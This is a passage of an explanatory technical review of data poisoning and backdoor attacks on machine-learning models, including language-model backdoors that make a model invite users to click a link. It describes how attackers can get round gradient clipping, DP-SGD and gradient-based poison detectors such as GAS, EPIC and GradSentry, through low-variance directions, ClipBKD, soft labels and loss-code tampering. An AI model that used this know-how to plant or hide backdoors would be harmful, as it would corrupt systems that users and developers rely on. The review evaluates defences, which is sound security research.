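| Ordinary gradients, less resistant direction | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

Alignment helps only up to a point, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Even with perfect alignment, this attacker needs twice as many poisons as before. The number of poisons has no such limit, but the attacker may not be able to supply enough of them. For example, when Hong and colleagues tightened their clipping limit, the average number of poisons in a successful attack rose from about one to more than five.

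The same formula applies to detectors that ignore gradient norms. GAS compares only the directions of gradients, so the attacker in the table could reduce the cosine similarity to 0.05 and still succeed with 20 poisons if each had a gradient norm of 40. A norm filter would probably flag these gradients, and clipping would shorten them. If a defence kept norms at or below 1 and removed examples with a similarity above 0.05, the attacker would need 800 poisons. None of the tests described below used this combination.

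#### Directions with little resistance

The clean data's resistance can differ enormously between directions. In the linear model from the first section, an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its input $x$. If the attacker shifts the parameters by a distance $s$ along a direction $v$ of length one, the error on each clean example changes by $s(v \cdot x)$. The clean data then push back along $v$ with a total force of

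$$R = s \sum_{i} (v \cdot x_i)^2$$

The resistance is therefore small in any direction along which the clean inputs have small projections. With 10,000 clean examples and a shift of 0.1, the resistance is 1,000 if the average squared projection is 1, but only 0.1 if the average is 0.0001. The gradient norm required of each of 100 perfectly aligned poisons falls from 10 to 0.001.

This method is a poor way to lower a model's overall accuracy, because a shift along $v$ changes the prediction on an input $x$ by $s(v \cdot x)$, which is tiny for ordinary inputs. It suits backdoors better, since a trigger can add something to the input that clean examples almost never contain.

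### Poisons designed to withstand clipping

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used low-resistance directions to test how much information a model trained with DP-SGD reveals in practice, compared with the limit set by its privacy guarantee. They added a few poisoned examples to the training data and tested whether their presence could be detected from the trained model.

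Ordinary backdoors were of little use for this because clipping weakened them too much. Jagielski and colleagues explain that such attacks rely on a large prediction error to produce a large gradient. Without clipping, doubling the error halves the number of poisoned examples needed, but once a gradient reaches the clipping limit, a larger error doesn't increase the clipped gradient's size.

Much of an ordinary backdoor's clipped gradient also comes from parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 5 by 5 pixels, each with a value of 1, in a corner that is black in every clean picture. The square has a norm of 5, so if the rest of the picture has a norm of 12, the whole picture has a norm of 13. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the picture, so after clipping to a norm of 1, the square's part has a norm of 5/13, or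 0.38. A poison that lay entirely in a direction with little clean variation could have a gradient with the full norm of 1 in that direction.

Jagielski and colleagues therefore chose poisons that pushed the model in the direction along which the clean data varied least. They designed this attack, ClipBKD, so that the poisons' gradients would be easy to distinguish from those of clean examples even after clipping.

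To measure the effect, they trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with $k$ poisons, then used a test on each model to guess whether its training data had contained the poisons. If the test answers yes for a share $p_1$ of the poisoned models and $p_0$ of the clean ones, the score is

$$\varepsilon_{LB} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

before a correction for chance. If one poison gives shares of 60% and 30%, for example, the score is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If it takes eight poisons to produce the same shares, the score is only 0.09. With 500 models of each type, the correction limits the score to 4.54, even if the test is right every time.

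The experiments used logistic regression and a small neural network with 32 hidden units. The FashionMNIST task was to distinguish T-shirts from trousers, with 3,000 training pictures of each. With clipping but no noise, the ordinary white-square backdoor scored at most 0.11. On average, ClipBKD scored 3.84 times as high as the ordinary backdoor on this dataset. On CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and cars, the ordinary backdoor never scored above zero, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the large number of poisons needed to affect a pretrained model.

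Clipping still weakened the new poisons. The table shows ClipBKD's best scores against the small FashionMNIST network when it was trained with clipping but no noise, for different amounts of randomness in its starting parameters.

| Randomness of the starting parameters | Clipping limit 0.5 | Clipping limit 1 | Clipping limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Half the usual amount | 0.29 | 0.95 | 2.36 |
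| Usual amount | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Twice the usual amount | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Tightening the clipping limit from 2 to 0.5 reduced the score by a factor of eight when training had its usual randomness. When the starting parameters were fixed, the test identified every model correctly at all three limits. Variation between training runs therefore hid much of the poisons' effect, and clipping hid more of it by shrinking it. Tightening the limit made little difference to training accuracy in this task, which stayed between 96% and 98% at every setting.

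A score 3.84 times as high means that the poisons had a much clearer effect on the model, but not necessarily that the model misclassified 3.84 times as many inputs. The attacks also used at most eight poisons, and the models were small.

Jagielski and colleagues did not test their poisons against a filter. ClipBKD withstands clipping by giving its gradients an unusual direction, so its poisons would evade a limit on gradient size, but a filter that uses direction, such as GAS or Sever, might catch them. Unusual directions don't seem to be essential for auditing. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a different poisoning attack, based on adversarial perturbations, performed about as well as ClipBKD against DP-SGD.

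### Other attempts to defeat gradient limits

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, tried to make gradients smaller by changing the labels of backdoor poisons. They lowered the label's probability for the attacker's class from the usual 1 to a value such as 0.4, and divided the rest equally among the other classes.

As calculated earlier, an untrained ten-class model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an error norm of about 0.95 for an ordinary label. With the softer label, the errors are −0.3 for the attacker's class and 0.033 for each of the other nine, so the norm is 0.32. The error points in the same direction but is a third as long.

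Ali and colleagues tested the idea against the gradient shaping defence of Hong and colleagues, with a clipping limit of 4 and a little noise. The attacker controlled 600 FashionMNIST training pictures, about 1%, and did not know the network's architecture or the defence's settings. On a simple network, ordinary backdoors succeeded 10% to 20% of the time, while backdoors with softer labels reached 63%.

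They suggest that the smaller gradients survived clipping, but this can't be the whole explanation, because clipping never reverses the order of two gradients' norms. With a clipping limit of 4, norms of 9 and 3 become 4 and 3, so the poison with the ordinary label still contributes the larger gradient. Success rates also varied considerably from epoch to epoch, which makes the 63% figure less reliable.

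On a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the result was reversed and ordinary labels worked better. Ali and colleagues believe this happened because the defence's noise had a greater effect on the smaller gradients. At the highest noise setting, the defence stopped the attack when 1% of the data was poisoned, but at 3% the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time. Adding poisons helped the attack more reliably than making the gradients smaller did. Softer labels also require a training set that accepts probabilities as labels, whereas ordinary classification datasets give each example a single class.

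In an appendix to *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching against a defence that combines clipping with increasing amounts of noise. They then considered an attacker who knew the noise level and allowed for it when preparing the poisons, which they describe as a good baseline counter-attack. But they clipped the average gradient of each batch, not the gradient of each example. This shrinks the contributions of poisoned and clean examples by the same factor, so it doesn't limit the influence of one unusual example. We can therefore learn little from the result about how gradient matching would fare against per-example clipping.

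Two of the papers discussed here cite *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) as evidence that attackers can defeat gradient limits, but it does not test gradient shaping or DP-SGD. It evaluates five other defences, which work by pruning neurons, reconstructing triggers or inspecting a model's inputs and internal activity. Yang and colleagues cite it for the claim that attackers can defeat robust training methods, including gradient shaping, by modifying gradient signals when they make the poisons. Geiping and colleagues cited it a year earlier for the same claim about DP-SGD.

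The paper's attacker is also more powerful than a data poisoner, because it trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download. The paper's results are still a useful warning about defences that assume a particular kind of attack. For instance, the defence STRIP assumes that every input containing the trigger will receive the same label. Veldanda and Garg tested it on a backdoor whose false label depended on the input's true class, and STRIP missed 99% of the inputs with the trigger.

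### Tests by the detectors' own developers

#### GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method against an attacker who optimised the poisons to evade it, and report that the method remained effective. They call the attacker "gray-box", meaning one with partial knowledge of the system. In their general threat model, the attacker knows any pretrained parameters and, where relevant, the training settings and clean data. The attacker doesn't know the random seed, which determines the order of batches and the starting values of any new parameters.

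An attacker who doesn't know the seed can train similar models but can't calculate the exact gradients that GAS will use. This matters because GAS adds up cosine similarities from many points in training, and a poison's gradient may look harmless at one checkpoint but resemble the target's at another.

Evading GAS also conflicts with the aim of a targeted attack, which needs the poisons' combined gradient to align with the target's. The attacker can avoid a high score on each poison by spreading the alignment over more of them. In an earlier example, 40 poisons of norm 1 had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target, which gives a combined push of 12. At a similarity of 0.1, the same push would require 120 poisons, and at 0.03 it would require 400. At some point, the poisons would no longer stand out from clean examples with similar scores.

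Hammoudeh and Lowd's result is encouraging, but it comes from the setting that suits GAS best. They assume the attacker can add only a limited number of examples, so those examples must be highly influential. That assumption doesn't cover an attacker who can add thousands of weak poisons.

#### EPIC

Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, but they did not test any attack designed to evade EPIC. They used published sets of poisoned data where available, to make the results reproducible, and created the Sleeper Agent poisons themselves with the standard attack. The attacks' low success rates therefore show how EPIC performs against attackers who did not take it into account.

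Yang and colleagues offer only an argument about adaptive attackers. EPIC drops isolated examples, so an adaptive attacker needs effective poisons whose gradients form clusters. The attacker could make poisons whose gradients change in similar ways throughout training, but Yang and colleagues expect this to take a prohibitive amount of computation and perhaps make the attack less effective.

The researchers argue that starting from similar photographs instead doesn't work, because small changes to similar images can lead to very different gradients in a neural network. They leave a more careful choice of starting photographs to future research.

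The argument is plausible for poisons made from different photographs, since matching the target's gradient from scratch is already difficult. But they didn't measure how much harder this would be, and a cluster of two can be enough to survive a round of EPIC. Copies of the same poison would also have identical gradients without any extra optimisation. A developer relying on EPIC would be wise to remove exact duplicates before training, which is easy to do.

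Attackers can adapt to some extent. Gradient matching already accounts for random changes to the training images, and Yang and colleagues note that Sleeper Agent does too. Accounting for EPIC might be much harder, but someone would have to try it to find out how much.

#### GradSentry

*GradSentry* reports a more detailed adaptive test. The attacker knew how the detector calculated its entropy score, how it set the threshold and which layer it used, but had to keep the same trigger and malicious invitation to click a link.

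The attack was meant to make the gradients of poisoned examples look like those of difficult clean ones. It added ordinary sentences to the prompt and placed part of the correct answer before the invitation. The researchers tested one version that kept 50% of the correct answer and another that kept 70%, each with 10% of the examples poisoned.

| Dataset | Correct answer kept | Attack success without a filter | Recall | F1 score | Attack success after filtering |
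|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 50% | 65.9% | 100% | 72.6% | 0% |
| WebQA | 70% | 98.1% | 100% | 72.0% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 50% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 70% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| CoQA | 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| CoQA | 70% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| NQ | 50% | 99.2% | 100% | 97.6% | 0% |
| NQ | 70% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.8% | 0% |

GradSentry found every poisoned example at both strengths. Its F1 scores were almost the same as in the main experiments, so the attack did little to make poisoned data harder to tell from clean data.

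But the test was less demanding than the attacker's knowledge suggests. The standard attack, which the researchers took from GraCeFul, already keeps the whole correct answer and adds the invitation to it, so keeping only 50% or 70% of the answer seems to remove ordinary text rather than add it. The ordinary sentences in the prompt probably had little effect too, because the output-layer gradient depends mainly on the words the model has to predict. If the loss covers only the answer, those words don't include the prompt.

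*GradSentry* concludes from the test that any change that preserves the backdoor also preserves its detectable signature. The test can't support such a general claim, because the attacker never changed the malicious output, and the length of that output alone may account for much of the score.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, however, the paper acknowledges that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisons with low entropy scores, and it claims robustness only against the attacks it tested. Such a search would be difficult because an attacker can't adjust words gradually, as they could the pixels of an image. Shrinking the gradients wouldn't lower the score, which ignores their size. The attacker would have to change how the gradient is distributed over its components while keeping the backdoor effective.

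All three evaluations came from the detectors' own developers, who have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for a successful attack. The evaluations are also hard to compare because their attackers differed. The attacker in the GAS test optimised against the detector, the one in the GradSentry test made two fixed changes to the text, and the EPIC paper only made an argument about a hypothetical attacker.

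### Attackers who control more than the data

The trade-off between size, number and alignment is harsher for an attacker who can only supply examples than for one with access to the training process. Federated learning shows the difference. Many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting parameter changes, called updates, to a central server, which averages them. The server can limit the norm of each update, much as DP-SGD limits the norm of each example's gradient.

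A malicious participant in federated learning can write an update directly, without finding a training example that produces it. The participant can point the update exactly in the desired direction, make it just short enough to pass the norm limit, and adjust it each round after seeing the latest model. A data poisoner has to choose examples before training begins and can influence their gradients only through their content. Successful attacks on norm limits in federated learning therefore don't show that a data poisoner could do the same.

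An attacker who controls the training code has even more freedom. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack that changes how the program calculates the loss, so that every batch also teaches the backdoor. The researchers tested it on an 18-layer image network protected by gradient shaping, with a clipping limit of 10 and a little noise. These settings stopped an ordinary attack that poisoned 1% of the data, but the attack on the code reached a success rate of 99% and left the model's accuracy unchanged at 66%.

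Gradient shaping relies on poisoned examples being a small minority whose influence it can limit. When the attacker changes the loss, there is no such minority, because every example's gradient contributes to the backdoor. A filter for unusual gradients would also have no clean examples to use for comparison.
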